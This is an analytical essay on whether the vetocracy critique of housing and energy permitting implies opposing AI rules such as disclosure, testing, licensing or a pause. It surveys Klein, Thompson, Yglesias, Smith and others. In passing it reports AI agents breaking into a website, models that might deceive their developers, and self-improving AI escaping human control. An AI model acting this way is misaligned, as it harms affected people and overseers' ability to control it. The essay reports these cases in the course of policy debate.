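# Whether the Vetocracy Critique Implies Opposition to Precautionary AI Regulation

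## What is the vetocracy critique, and which AI rules are in dispute?

Vetocracy is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a political system in which so many actors can block a decision that little gets done. American writers on housing, energy and transport have borrowed the word to explain why rich places, California above all, build so little. Their remedy, which they call abundance, is a political programme to make more housing, energy, infrastructure and science by removing obstacles and strengthening government's ability to deliver. Governments have also begun to write rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some proposals would make a company wait for official approval before it releases a model. Abundance writers object to long waits for approval of apartment buildings, which raises the question of whether their objection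 covers AI as well.

### Fukuyama's word

Fukuyama's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) defines vetocracy as the process by which American checks and balances make it extremely difficult for electoral majorities to reach collective decisions. He was writing mainly about national politics, and his example was the government shutdown of October 2013, when one wing of one party could threaten the working of the whole federal government. In *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (The American Interest, 2016), he shortened the definition to "rule by veto" and applied it to local decisions about bridges and harbours. His *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* lists corporations, labour unions, homeowners and non-profit organisations among the groups that now hold vetoes.

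A veto point is a stage at which some person or body can stop a project or delay it indefinitely. Delay counts because it often has the same effect as a refusal. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires public agencies to study and disclose a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Any party can sue over the study, even anonymously. Only 5 per cent of these suits overturn a project, according to Fukuyama's 2016 essay, but many banks will not lend while a suit is pending, and opponents can sue again each time an agency makes a new decision about the project. Established environmental groups file just 13 per cent of the suits, while business competitors, trade associations, unions and private individuals file more than two-thirds.

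Fukuyama writes mostly about a government that cannot act. Ezra Klein broadened the idea during the coronavirus pandemic. In a Vox essay, which Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy* quotes at length, he argued that too many actors can veto building, both at every level of government and in the private sector. Without this broader version, the critique would barely apply to AI developers, most of which are private companies. Fukuyama's narrower version still applies to the politicians who would regulate them. The Institute for Progress' *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* lists five structural obstacles to new policy in Washington, all of which a federal AI bill would face: two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, a separately elected president, regulation through lawsuits, and federalism.

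According to Astral Codex Ten, veto points pile up because concerned citizens add one whenever they want to prevent a particular kind of harm, and hardly anyone removes one. Officials face reporters and protesters if they approve a bad project, but usually face nobody if they fail to approve a good one.

### What *Abundance* argues

Klein and Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at The Atlantic, turned this diagnosis into a book, *Abundance* (Simon & Schuster, 18 March 2025). Its thesis, on the fourth page, is that Americans need to "build and invent more of what we need". Few people would disagree with that, but the book's explanation of why it does not happen is contentious. The book argues that rules reformers wrote for the problems of the 1970s now often prevent the dense housing and green energy that would help with the problems of the 2020s. Thompson told MPR News, in *Derek Thompson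 and Ezra Klein’s new book looks at ‘failed liberal policies’* (2025), that liberalism had gone from a politics of building to a politics of blocking.

The reformers meant well and had good reason to act. Klein and Thompson, who wrote *Abundance* (2025), described in a talk for the Long Now Foundation the filthy air and water of mid-century America, and Thompson credited the environmental laws with answering the problems of their time. He objects that the same legal tools for stopping projects now hinder solar farms and infill apartments.

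California's high-speed railway is one of their main examples. Voters approved money for it in 2008, when the state expected to spend about $33 billion and finish around 2020. By 2025 no part of it was open to passengers and the estimate for the full line had reached $110 billion, as Klein said on the podcast 99% Invisible (*Build, Interrupted*). Environmental clearance of the route began in 2012 and was unfinished at the end of 2024.

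Klein's objection to the environmental laws is fairly narrow. They require an agency to show that it has studied every effect that a court has ever counted as environmental, but not that a project is good for the environment. Klein told Mars that he did not want such laws to disappear. He wanted officials to judge quickly whether a project does more good than harm, and to treat a solar array differently from an oil refinery.

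### One parking lot in San Francisco

The same podcast episode opens with a parking lot that belonged to the department store Nordstrom. Mars says developers proposed nearly 500 apartments there in 2022, and the preliminary review, in which planners only list the studies and permits a project will need, took over 500 days.

The city's papers do not support this. The San Francisco Planning Department's *Executive Summary* (2021) shows that the developer, Build Inc., applied for the preliminary assessment on 17 November 2017 and received it on 17 May 2018, six months later. The larger number may be a citywide average that someone mistakenly applied to this assessment. The California Department of Housing and Community Development's *San Francisco Housing Policy and Practice Review* (2023) reports an average of 523 days for a housing project to win planning approval in the city, compared with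 385 in the next slowest place in the state.

The actual process was still slow. City planners controlled the pace at first. Build filed its main applications in October 2018, and on 2 October 2019 the department gave notice that the 27-storey, 495-home building needed a full environmental impact report. The public then had 61 days from March 2020 to comment on a draft, and the planners had to answer every environmental point in writing, which took until 26 May 2021. Few people seem to have objected to the tower. By June the department had received five letters in favour and one against, which was about traffic.

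The seven-member Planning Commission could then have blocked the project by refusing to certify the environmental report or to grant either of the separate approvals needed for the building's size and extra floor space. It certified the report on 29 July 2021. A month later a neighbourhood group, the Yerba Buena Neighborhood Consortium, appealed to the city's elected legislature, the Board of Supervisors. On 26 October 2021 the supervisors overturned the certification by eight votes to three (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Conditionally Reversing the Final Environmental Impact Report Certification*). Their reasons were displacement of residents and earthquake stability, according to SFist's *Supes Shoot Down 27-Story SoMa Residential Tower Over Earthquake, Displacement Concerns* (2021).

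Supporters of the tower also sued the city over the reversal, and a judge threw out most of their case, as SFist's *Judge Pretty Much Shoots Down YIMBY Lawsuit Against SF Over Rejected High-Rise* (2022) recounts. (YIMBY, for "yes in my backyard", is the pro-housing movement.) The planners meanwhile redid parts of the report. The San Francisco Planning Department's *469 Stevenson Street Project* (2023) dates the new draft to 2 November 2022 and the responses to another round of comments to 5 April 2023. The commission approved the project on 20 April, and a notice from the San Francisco Planning Department (2023) records that the appeal period ended on 23 May with no appeal. Opponents could still have sued, though SFYIMBY's *Second Wind For 469 Stevenson Street in SoMa, San Francisco* (2023) describes a new state procedure that streamlined such challenges.

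The project took five years and five months to go from first application to final approval, and the supervisors' reversal accounts for about eighteen months of that. It then needed permits to build. The California Department of Housing and Community Development found that the city took 605 days on average to issue a building permit to a project that already had planning approval, and that local rules made every permit discretionary and open to appeal.

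The site was still a parking lot in 2026, when Build asked for more time and blamed the housing market and restrictive financing, according to SFYIMBY's *Entitlement Extension Requested for 469 Stevenson Street in SoMa, San Francisco* (2026). This makes it harder to blame vetoes alone. 48 Hills' *The SoMa project that created a furor in the Assembly race* argued at the time of the second review that the supervisors had only sent an inadequate report back for revision, and that nobody was about to build the tower anyway. Perhaps a tower with a secure approval in 2021 would have been financed before costs rose, but nobody can now test that.

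A comparison within San Francisco gives better evidence that discretion causes delay. SB 35, a state law, removes local discretion over certain projects with affordable housing. The median SB 35 project got through the city's planning department in 3.42 months, while other projects took two years or longer. Only projects that meet set standards qualify for SB 35, so the two groups differ in more than procedure, but the gap is very large.

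### Fewer obstacles and a more capable government

The critique concerns state capacity, government's ability to do what it has decided to do, as well as veto points. Fukuyama wants fewer veto points and real authority delegated to the parts of government that have to carry out the public's wishes. He had already warned in the 2013 essay that simply eliminating regulation was not necessarily the solution, because markets alone will not secure ends such as civil rights and environmental protection. He blamed the legalistic way Americans regulate more than the amount of regulation.

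His contrasting case in the 2016 essay is Germany, where a single authority decides what an environmental review must cover, carries it out, usually in around six months, and grants or refuses the whole application. Few parties have the right to sue, and they have one month to do it. German projects still run late, as Berlin's airport did. The authority can refuse a project after reviewing it, but few others can reopen its decision.

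Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, describes this as deregulating the state, whereas the left and right used to argue about deregulating the market. Many readers on the right skip this idea. Lindsey (2025), in *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles*, said that the right still puts its energy into making government as small as possible, and that only a tiny group there cares about making it work. The economist Tyler Cowen, who argues for what he calls state-capacity libertarianism, is a well-known exception. Reason's *The Abundance Agenda Promises Everything to Everyone All at Once* is more typical of how libertarians have responded. It welcomes the attack on zoning and occupational licensing but is wary of the desire to make way for government megaprojects.

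How the critique applies to AI depends largely on how much of it one accepts. Someone who wants only fewer obstacles will see any approval requirement as a drawback, but someone who also wants a capable government has to ask whether an agency could examine a model competently and decide within weeks.

### From disclosure to a ban

Precautionary regulation restrains an activity before harm has been shown, because the possible harm is grave or uncertain. Requiring a factory owner to show that the discharge is safe before the factory opens is precautionary, while fining the factory after it has poisoned a river is not. California's environmental review is also precautionary because the study must come before construction, so an attack on permits can look like an attack on precaution itself. The feared harms from frontier AI include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and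 systems that their developers can no longer control.

People who argue about "AI regulation" may have very different rules in mind. From lightest to heaviest, the main kinds are these:

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can say no to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and what it knows about a model's risks | No one; officials can penalise a missing or false statement |
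| Incident reporting | Tell a public authority about serious failures, usually by a deadline | No one; officials can penalise silence |
| Required testing | Check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release | No one, if the law requires only the test; an agency or outside tester, if release depends on the result |
| Licensing | Apply to a public authority and wait for approval before training or release | The authority |
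| Ban or pause | Refrain from training or releasing the models that the rule covers | The lawmakers, who have refused everyone in advance |

A law that covers only disclosure and incident reporting is a transparency law, and California's SB 53 of 2025 is mainly of this kind. Required testing is harder to classify, because a company that only has to run tests and file the results can still release any model, but it needs someone's consent if it has to pass them.

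A rule's place on this scale does not determine how many veto points it creates. The law that delayed the San Francisco tower is largely a disclosure law, but outsiders could use it to block the project because construction had to wait while they challenged whether the disclosure was adequate. An AI disclosure rule could have the same effect if any citizen could delay a release by disputing the company's safety plan. A licensing rule with one agency, a firm deadline and no third-party appeals would create only one veto point, though a powerful one.

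Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, falls outside the scale because it normally applies after the harm occurs. A developer facing liability doesn't need permission to release a model, but may have to compensate the people it injures. Some bills add a private right of action, which lets private parties as well as public officials sue to enforce the law. These parties may have a veto if a judge can order the company to withhold a model while the case is pending, but not if they can sue only for money.

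## What do abundance writers say about frontier AI and its regulation?

The writers who argued against vetoes in housing and energy hold different views on AI, and some have changed theirs since *Abundance* came out in March 2025. Several now write that AI could be catastrophic, but they have different catastrophes in mind, and a rule that would help against one might not help against another.

### AI in *Abundance*

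Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* opens with a vignette of life in 2050, in which AI has created widely shared wealth. In DiResta, Frazier and colleagues' *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (2025), a podcast interview from the day the book was published, Thompson described the vignette as three pages of science fiction about a world that gets everything right, with clean energy, plentiful housing, supersonic airliners and no poverty. He brought it up to explain that he and Klein are not libertarians, because they have explicit goals and think government must do much of the work of reaching them. He also said that markets do not account for pollution and governments can, so he has no general objection to public action against harms to bystanders.

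Thompson's model of a capable government is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. Officials backed several vaccine technologies without knowing which would work, paid companies to speed up their trials, contracted with the glassmaker Corning for vials that would survive extreme cold, and then gave the vaccine away. Thompson calls a government that works like this a "bottleneck detective". It removes obstacles, but also chooses a goal in advance and spends heavily on it.

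Kevin Frazier, one of the interviewers, raised AI directly. Klein had been writing that artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might arrive as soon as the next year, and that the country was not ready. Thompson replied with two other priorities. He wanted housing "by right", meaning that projects that meet the building code get permission quickly and without further review, and infrastructure laws with fewer side conditions. His reply suggests that AI was not central to the programme as he saw it then, but it doesn't prove that he thought AI unimportant, because Frazier had let him choose what to answer.

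### Klein on aims, choke points and control

Klein was writing about AI well before the book. In *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (The New York Times, 26 February 2023), he complained that people were stuck on what the technology could do, when they should be asking how it would be used and who would decide. He took seriously the writer Ted Chiang's warning about capitalism and technology, and added that governments' possible uses of AI were frightening too. Another early column, reprinted in *Ezra Klein on AI*, was about speed. Klein no longer thought anyone could guess what life would be like in 10 or 20 years.

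That July, in 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI and what DC could do about it* (2023), Klein advised people who wanted to slow AI down to demand better AI rather than a pause. Developers would have to build in quality, safety and explainability (the ability to find out why a system gives the answers it does). He also thought the AI safety community had neglected the handful of people in Washington who write legislation.

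If Congress turned Klein's demand into law, the result would probably look most like required testing, since someone would have to check whether a model was good enough. A company whose model failed might have to hold it back, so the law could still create a veto. But the company would clearly be able to get past that veto by fixing the model, while opponents of an apartment tower often give its developer no comparably clear way to satisfy them.

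By early 2025 Klein sounded gloomier. *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment* quotes a column he wrote soon after the release of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that cost under $6 million to train and that he described as light enough to run on a personal computer. He had seen little to make him optimistic about getting AI regulation right, and he asked whether anyone would know which models existed to regulate even if lawmakers managed it. This is a serious problem for licensing in particular, because an agency can't refuse a license to a developer it can't find.

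Klein connected AI to the case for building in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)*, his 7 March 2025 conversation with Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence and suggested layoffs as an early step. Klein answered that officials first had to decide what they wanted the AI to do. He saw this as an everyday version of alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend.

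He then gave the example of drug development. He expected that within five to ten years, AI tools would propose molecules much more likely to get through trials. More good candidates would mean more testing, and researchers already struggle to get enough laboratory animals and human volunteers. He expected something similar in energy, where AI might discover better materials and the government's ability to issue permits would matter more. In general, he thought AI would produce much more of something than a bottleneck elsewhere could handle.

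He therefore advised government to let agencies move people to wherever the new bottleneck was, and to give civil servants more power, including the power to hire and fire. He objected to dismissing people before the AI that would replace them had shown it could do the work. His example was officials who recovered money for victims of financial scams, which he expected AI to make easier.

This abundance argument is about what happens after an AI model exists, so it doesn't settle what should happen before a company releases one. Someone could want faster trials for AI-designed molecules and still want careful checks on the model that designs them.

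Cowen also asked which objection to abundance troubled Klein most. Klein said that the programme has no clear way to handle "voice", the chance for citizens to object to something that will harm them. He did not want to abolish it, but he said that the people who turn up to planning meetings are seldom typical, and that those who know how to use the public comment periods on federal regulations are mostly lobbyists and organised interests.

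A year later, Klein was looking at organised money in AI politics. *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026) quotes what he said about Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York, when introducing an interview of 21 April 2026. A political fund called Leading the Future was paying for advertisements that attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir. Klein pointed out that the fund's largest donors included co-founders of OpenAI, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and of Palantir itself.

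In The New York Times on 31 May 2026, Klein argued that the AI policy debate had focused almost entirely on preventing harm and had neglected what AI could do for the public. *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), a blog post, includes the AI model Claude's summary of the column. Klein wanted a frontier model under public control, cheap computing for universities and public agencies, and new public datasets. Citing Operation Warp Speed, he also wanted guaranteed markets, in which the government promises in advance to pay for AI-driven solutions to public problems. As evidence that public investment matters, he pointed to the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that governments have funded since the 1970s and that AI researchers later relied on to predict how proteins fold.

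None of these proposals restricts AI developers. They come from the part of the abundance movement that wants government to do more, and Klein proposed them in addition to protections against harm. *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms*, another digest of the column, lists those harms as job loss, surveillance, bioweapons, concentration of wealth and loss of control.

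In the autumn Klein returned to loss of control, which he attributed mainly to competition rather than a rogue machine. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) recounts and criticises his column of 18 October, which imagines a button that would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. Pressing it would also put AI so far ahead that people would barely understand the world they lived in. AI, Klein wrote, "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". His example was his own father, a mathematician, who saw OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Klein argues that companies and governments that refuse to hand decisions over to AI lose to competitors that do, so people lose control through a series of rational steps, a process he calls gradual disempowerment.

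The rewards of pressing the button resemble the 2050 the book describes, and Klein was no longer sure he would accept them. None of the usual rules would clearly help. Tests before release can check whether a model assists with weapons or deceives its developers, but the model in Klein's story may be safe, obedient and very good at its job. A ban would stop that model, but it would also prevent the cures.

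Fondacaro, whose background is in law and psychology, thinks Klein is wrong to make control of AI depend on understanding it. Hardly anyone understands the physics of an MRI scanner, yet society controls scanners through regulation, licensing, liability and professional norms. On this view, people keep control of AI if they have a real say in how institutions use it. This reasonably answers the worry that people won't understand AI, but it relies on public voice, which Klein had told Cowen abundance does not know how to handle.

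### Thompson and Yglesias on self-improving AI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build AI that improves itself. Thompson and the columnist Matthew Yglesias each published an essay on the danger within a week. Yglesias counts as an abundance writer because of his work for the pro-housing movement, which Thompson called formative for *Abundance* in the 2025 podcast interview.

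*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) discusses an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, the car and the internet. The complaint about blocked solar farms assumes that everyone knows roughly what good and harm a solar farm can do. If AI is normal in this sense, officials can learn about it in the same way, from use, but if it isn't, they may have much less evidence when they decide whether to approve a model.

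Thompson's September essay, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. He explains the fear in stages. Chatbots answer questions, more capable models carry out long tasks alone, and later models could learn to train their own successors. If each version then builds a stronger one at machine speed, AI could move beyond human control.

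Thompson is puzzled that the people describing this danger are also building the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly urged a global pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he supports plans to slow down. In July, more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter warning that development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Most of them then went back to work and announced, sometimes almost boastfully, that progress was speeding up. Thompson imagines a future species reading these letters and concluding that the writers were deluded, because they were convinced they had no choice.

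This is an odd case for the vetocracy critique. In San Francisco, outsiders want to stop a developer who wants to build, whereas in Thompson's account the AI developers seem, to judge by their words, to be begging the world to force them to slow down. If he has read their behaviour correctly, voluntary promises are not worth much, and only a rule that binds every laboratory would let one of them slow down without losing ground to the rest. Thompson also asks whether the fears rest on misconceptions about AI and about China. His diagnosis makes outside restraint look more reasonable, but it does not make him a supporter of licensing or a pause.

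Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, is less puzzled by people who work on AI while fearing it, because he has been talking to them since before ChatGPT. In 2015 Google was more or less alone in serious AI research. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit because they feared that one self-interested company would own a dangerous technology. Much of the industry therefore began as a safety project. Someone who joined for that reason can believe the work might kill everyone and still think it better to stay.

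Most people doubt AI developers' warnings because they assume that anyone who thought AI development was dangerous would not be doing it. They take the warnings for marketing, or for an attempt to get rules that suit the big companies. Some on the left add that talk of catastrophe distracts from jobs and discrimination. Yglesias thinks Coxon's resignation mattered because it was what an ordinary person would expect from someone who believed the work was dangerous. The public was also more willing to listen after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face that summer.

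Yglesias says he wants to find the right "order of operations" for preventing a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement. He isn't against all restraint, and he criticises opponents of regulation who dismiss worried people as weirdos instead of arguing about the danger. But his aim doesn't commit him to any particular policy, since a testing law, a licence or an international agreement could each serve it. He also says that safety includes private testing and evaluation before release, and that people in the field no longer regard complete openness as desirable. Both points describe good laboratory practice, which a law might or might not require.

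He sensibly asks sceptics to state their doubts about the risk itself. The request reflects his own argument, which bases the case for caution on the size of the danger and doesn't draw on the case for building apartments.

### Smith, Piper and the obedient machine

The economics writer Noah Smith has moved furthest. In December, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was not very afraid that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would destroy humanity. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build superintelligence. Smith wrote that one can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, and that people who had feared agriculture in the same way would still be hunter-gatherers. He admitted that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that anyone who wanted to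 be absolutely sure it never did should arrest whoever tried to build it. But he preferred to see how far technology could go.

Of all these writers' remarks about AI risk, this one by Smith comes closest to the spirit of the case for building. It treats stagnation as a real loss, which advocates of caution tend not to count. It is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a month of testing. In the same essay, Smith promised to suggest ways to reduce the risk. He also said that something else about AI did scare him.

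By the following summer, Smith was writing about engineered disease. *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026) tells a story set in 2029, in which a miserable teenager finds a Chinese model with its safety limits removed. He asks it for viruses that would wipe out humanity and has it look for a laboratory that will make them. The model is not at the frontier, and Smith points out that it is "well-aligned", in that it does exactly what the boy tells it and nothing more.

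So Smith's danger is nearly the opposite of the one Coxon resigned over, which came from a system that nobody could control. The difference affects which rule would help. An American agency that licensed only the most capable American models would not cover the model in Smith's story. A check on orders at the biological laboratory might stop the boy whichever model he used. That check would also be a veto point, but in a different industry, and it would not restrict AI developers.

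Smith (2026) responded to Coxon on 14 September in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Smith's two missing pieces are that sceptics are not "properly scared" and that China isn't either. China matters to both of his worries because it could supply the stripped-down model in his story and could continue a race that American companies had agreed to slow. On 4 December, Smith and Naam (2026) returned to the viruses in *AI biosecurity*. Smith now considers them humanity's most pressing issue.

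Kelsey Piper, a journalist who now writes for the magazine The Argument, was worried about AI earlier than most abundance writers. Yglesias had her on his podcast in March 2021 to make the case for caring about AI safety, and The Ezra Klein Show has listed her article "The Case for Taking A.I. Seriously as a Threat to Humanity" among its references. She influenced Yglesias long before the book *Abundance* was published, so he probably did not take up AI safety as an afterthought to its programme.

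### Chilson against a ban

Neil Chilson also uses the word "abundance", but for a different politics. He is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the libertarian magazine Reason is titled *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, and its subtitle calls the book an extreme proposal to outlaw promising AI progress.

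Chilson objected to the same book that Smith did in 2025, and both thought following its advice would sacrifice too much progress. Smith accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone but would not give up invention for that reason, while Chilson denies that the threat is real. Someone who denies the threat has little reason to accept even a short delay to prevent extinction, although other harms, such as fraud, might still justify one. If you accept the danger but want to keep inventing, as Smith did, you have to weigh the progress each rule would sacrifice against the danger it would remove.

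### The positions compared

| Writer | Danger in view | Position on rules |
|---|---|---|
| Klein, October 2026 | People cede control, step by step, to AI they cannot follow | Preferred demands for better AI to a pause (2023); wants public investment as well as protection (2026) |
| Thompson, September 2026 | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Doubts that laboratories will restrain themselves; asks whether their fears are sound |
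| Yglesias, September 2026 | A reckless sprint to self-improving AI | Wants to prevent the sprint, by steps in the right order |
| Smith, December 2026 | Viruses that people design with AI | Opposed giving up new technology out of fear (2025); wants sceptics and China to take the danger seriously (2026) |
| Piper, 2021 | A threat to humanity as a whole | Made the case for public concern |
| Chilson, undated | Rejects the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone | Opposes outlawing it |

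Smith's change between 2025 and late 2026 is the easiest to document, but it is easy to exaggerate. He went from being "not very afraid" of superintelligence to wanting other people to be scared, yet the danger he ranks first is still a person using obedient AI to do harm. Thompson went from passing over a question about artificial general intelligence to writing at length about self-improving AI. The news had changed a good deal in those eighteen months, so his choice of subject may have changed more than his views.

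Klein was uneasy about AI throughout. In March 2025 he talked mostly about choke points that would keep its benefits from the public, and by October 2026 he was asking whether those benefits were worth what people would give up for them. Yglesias's beliefs about the risk seem to have changed least. He had heard the warnings so often since 2021 that he thought little of Coxon's resignation at first, and decided it was important only when he saw how many other people thought so.

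## Does opposition to AI rules follow from the critique's own premises?

Abundance writers rarely set out their case against vetoes step by step. Put formally, it would run roughly like this:

1. The blocked thing is valuable.
2. The harms people fear from it are small, local or reversible.
3. Many actors can block it, and they answer to hardly anyone for doing so.
4. Delay is itself a harm.
5. Nobody answers for the cost of delay.

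The critique's conclusion is that government should take away most of the power to block. All five premises are plausible for an apartment building. Approving one by mistake causes some shade and traffic, and if it is blocked, the people who would have lived there never find out whom to blame. Anyone who uses the critique to oppose an AI rule has to show that the premises also hold for frontier AI and that the rule gives someone the power to block something.

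### The premises applied to frontier AI

Few people in this debate deny that frontier AI is valuable. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) expects immense benefits from making intelligence more freely available, including help against other threats to humanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) says AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created.

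But not every product of a valuable technology is valuable. In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, Yglesias accepts that technological progress has been the main source of human betterment but denies that each new technology is therefore good. His counterexamples include crack, cigarettes and cheaper ways to make fentanyl. He made the point again this April in *Technological progress isn't always good* (Yglesias 2026). A testing rule stops particular models, so it should be judged by the value of the models that fail the test. One of his readers answered that techno-optimists don't think every invention is good, but don't trust activists and officials to pick out the bad ones. That is a better argument than the one Yglesias attacked, but it is about who should decide, and the value of AI doesn't settle that.

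The most disputed premise is that the harms are small, local or reversible. Andreessen grants that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but he calls the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error, because software is not alive and has no goals. If the researchers who fear losing control of AI are right, the premise is false. Cowen takes neither side. He thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of so radical a technology, and that every specific scenario is unlikely. Someone who holds that view can't assume the harms are small. Cowen instead favors going ahead because he thinks the stable world Americans are used to is ending anyway, so rejecting AI would not preserve it.

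Michael Nielsen (2024) offers a partial explanation for this disagreement in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*. Nielsen is a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks and later doubted that he should have worked on them. He suspects that many economists are unmoved because they have little sense of the physical world's hidden destructive potential, while physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity. If he is right, more argument about AI in particular may not lead the two groups to agree.

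The premise that many unaccountable actors can block a project fits frontier AI worst. A disclosure law gives nobody the power to stop a release, and a licensing law could give that power to a single agency. The objection about accountability remains. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) objects to credentialed experts who are unelected, unaccountable and insulated from the consequences of their decisions. An AI agency could easily turn out like that. But elected politicians can change an agency's powers if they dislike its decisions, and they have no similar control over an anonymous litigant who objects to a tower.

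Delay does harm people if AI is anywhere near as useful as its supporters expect. Andreessen writes that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder. The point is sound without the word "murder", since if a cure arrives a year late, a year's worth of patients go without it. Cowen adds a harm that delaying housing doesn't cause. If America waits, he expects to face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. The premise holds, but the size of the harm depends on the length of the delay. A month of testing would do much less harm than a delay as long as the San Francisco tower's five years and five months, and it may uncover something officials needed to know.

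The claim that nobody answers for the harm caused by delay is about half true. An official who holds back a good model would have the same lopsided incentives as a city planner, because the patients who might have benefited will never know it. But the developer will know, and it can say which model the agency held up and what was lost by waiting. The AI industry also has lawyers and a well-funded political operation to make that case, while the future tenants of an unbuilt tower have nothing comparable.

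The vetocracy critique is a reason to keep any review of AI short and the number of reviewers small. It supports having no review at all only if one also assumes that AI's harms would be small, and supporters of the rules reject that assumption.

### Counting vetoes and measuring strictness

The vetocracy critique is mostly a case for fewer vetoes, which is a different demand from weaker vetoes. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) provides a way to separate the two. He defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before the status quo can change. In his theory, change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

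Suppose a legislature is deciding how many days of testing an AI developer must do before release, and the law now requires none. Each veto player has a favourite number and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Someone who wants 20 days will accept anything under 40, because 39 is closer to 20 than zero is. Someone who wants 50 days will accept anything under 100. If both must agree, any requirement from 1 to 39 days can pass.

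If a third person who wants 30 days and will accept anything under 60 also gets a veto, the range does not change. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because their preference lies between those of the existing players. If the newcomer wanted 5 days, the range would shrink to between 1 and 9, and if the newcomer wanted no testing, nothing could pass. One veto player who wants something very different can therefore narrow the range more than any number of absorbed players. Tsebelis gives the example of the French presidency, which adds no obstacle when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and it had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

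Reviewers of buildings and AI models are less predictable than this, so a little probability helps. Suppose a project needs the approval of twenty reviewers, each of whom approves 95 per cent of projects, independently of the others. The share that gets through is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a project needs approval from twenty independent reviewers, and each approves 95 per cent of projects, only about 36 per cent survive, although no single reviewer is unreasonable. This is a simple version of the vetocracy critique, and it is a powerful argument against adding reviewers. But a single reviewer who approves only 30 per cent of projects blocks more than all twenty together, and it would take 24 of the lenient reviewers to block as many.

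The result depends heavily on the reviewers deciding independently. If all twenty apply the same test to the same facts, they reject the same projects and 95 per cent still get through, much as adding an absorbed veto player changes nothing. The extra reviewers can then only add delay. Twenty one-month reviews take twenty months in sequence or one month in parallel.

This arithmetic also counts every refusal as a loss, which is roughly fair for apartments but not for anything that might be dangerous. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 95 per cent of harmless models and half of dangerous ones. Two reviewers would let through a quarter of the dangerous models and about 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Twenty would stop practically every dangerous model, but also nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones. A second reviewer could well be worth having, but a twentieth would be hard to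 justify.

So knowing that an AI licensing law has only one veto point doesn't help much, because the agency might approve nearly everything, or so little that the licence amounts to a ban. Fear of a very strict regulator is reasonable, but it concerns the standard the regulator applies, which an attack on the number of vetoes doesn't address.

### One dial for progress

Someone can accept all of this and still oppose a narrow AI safety rule, believing that narrow rules eventually broaden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, described the theory behind this view in his June 2023 essay *The Dial of Progress*, which he discussed on EconTalk (2023) later that month.

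According to the theory, society has one general attitude to progress, which determines how often people need permission to do things, whether they are building houses, power stations or AI. Politics is too crude for fine adjustments, so public talk of danger from AI makes society more restrictive about everything. A careful exception to prevent extinction would be ideal, but on this view people who ask for one will instead get rules that favour established companies and hamper everyday uses of AI without removing the danger, and a more timid society where it is harder to build anything. Someone who believes the theory would therefore support progress in public and work on preventing extinction behind the scenes.

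The vetocracy critique's strongest argument against AI rules is that even a good rule would be a mistake if it made housing and energy harder to build. It is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the doubtful premises about AI.

Mowshowitz ascribed the theory to Cowen and Andreessen while trying to explain why two people he respected had just published arguments about AI that he found bizarrely poor. Their texts only partly support that attribution.

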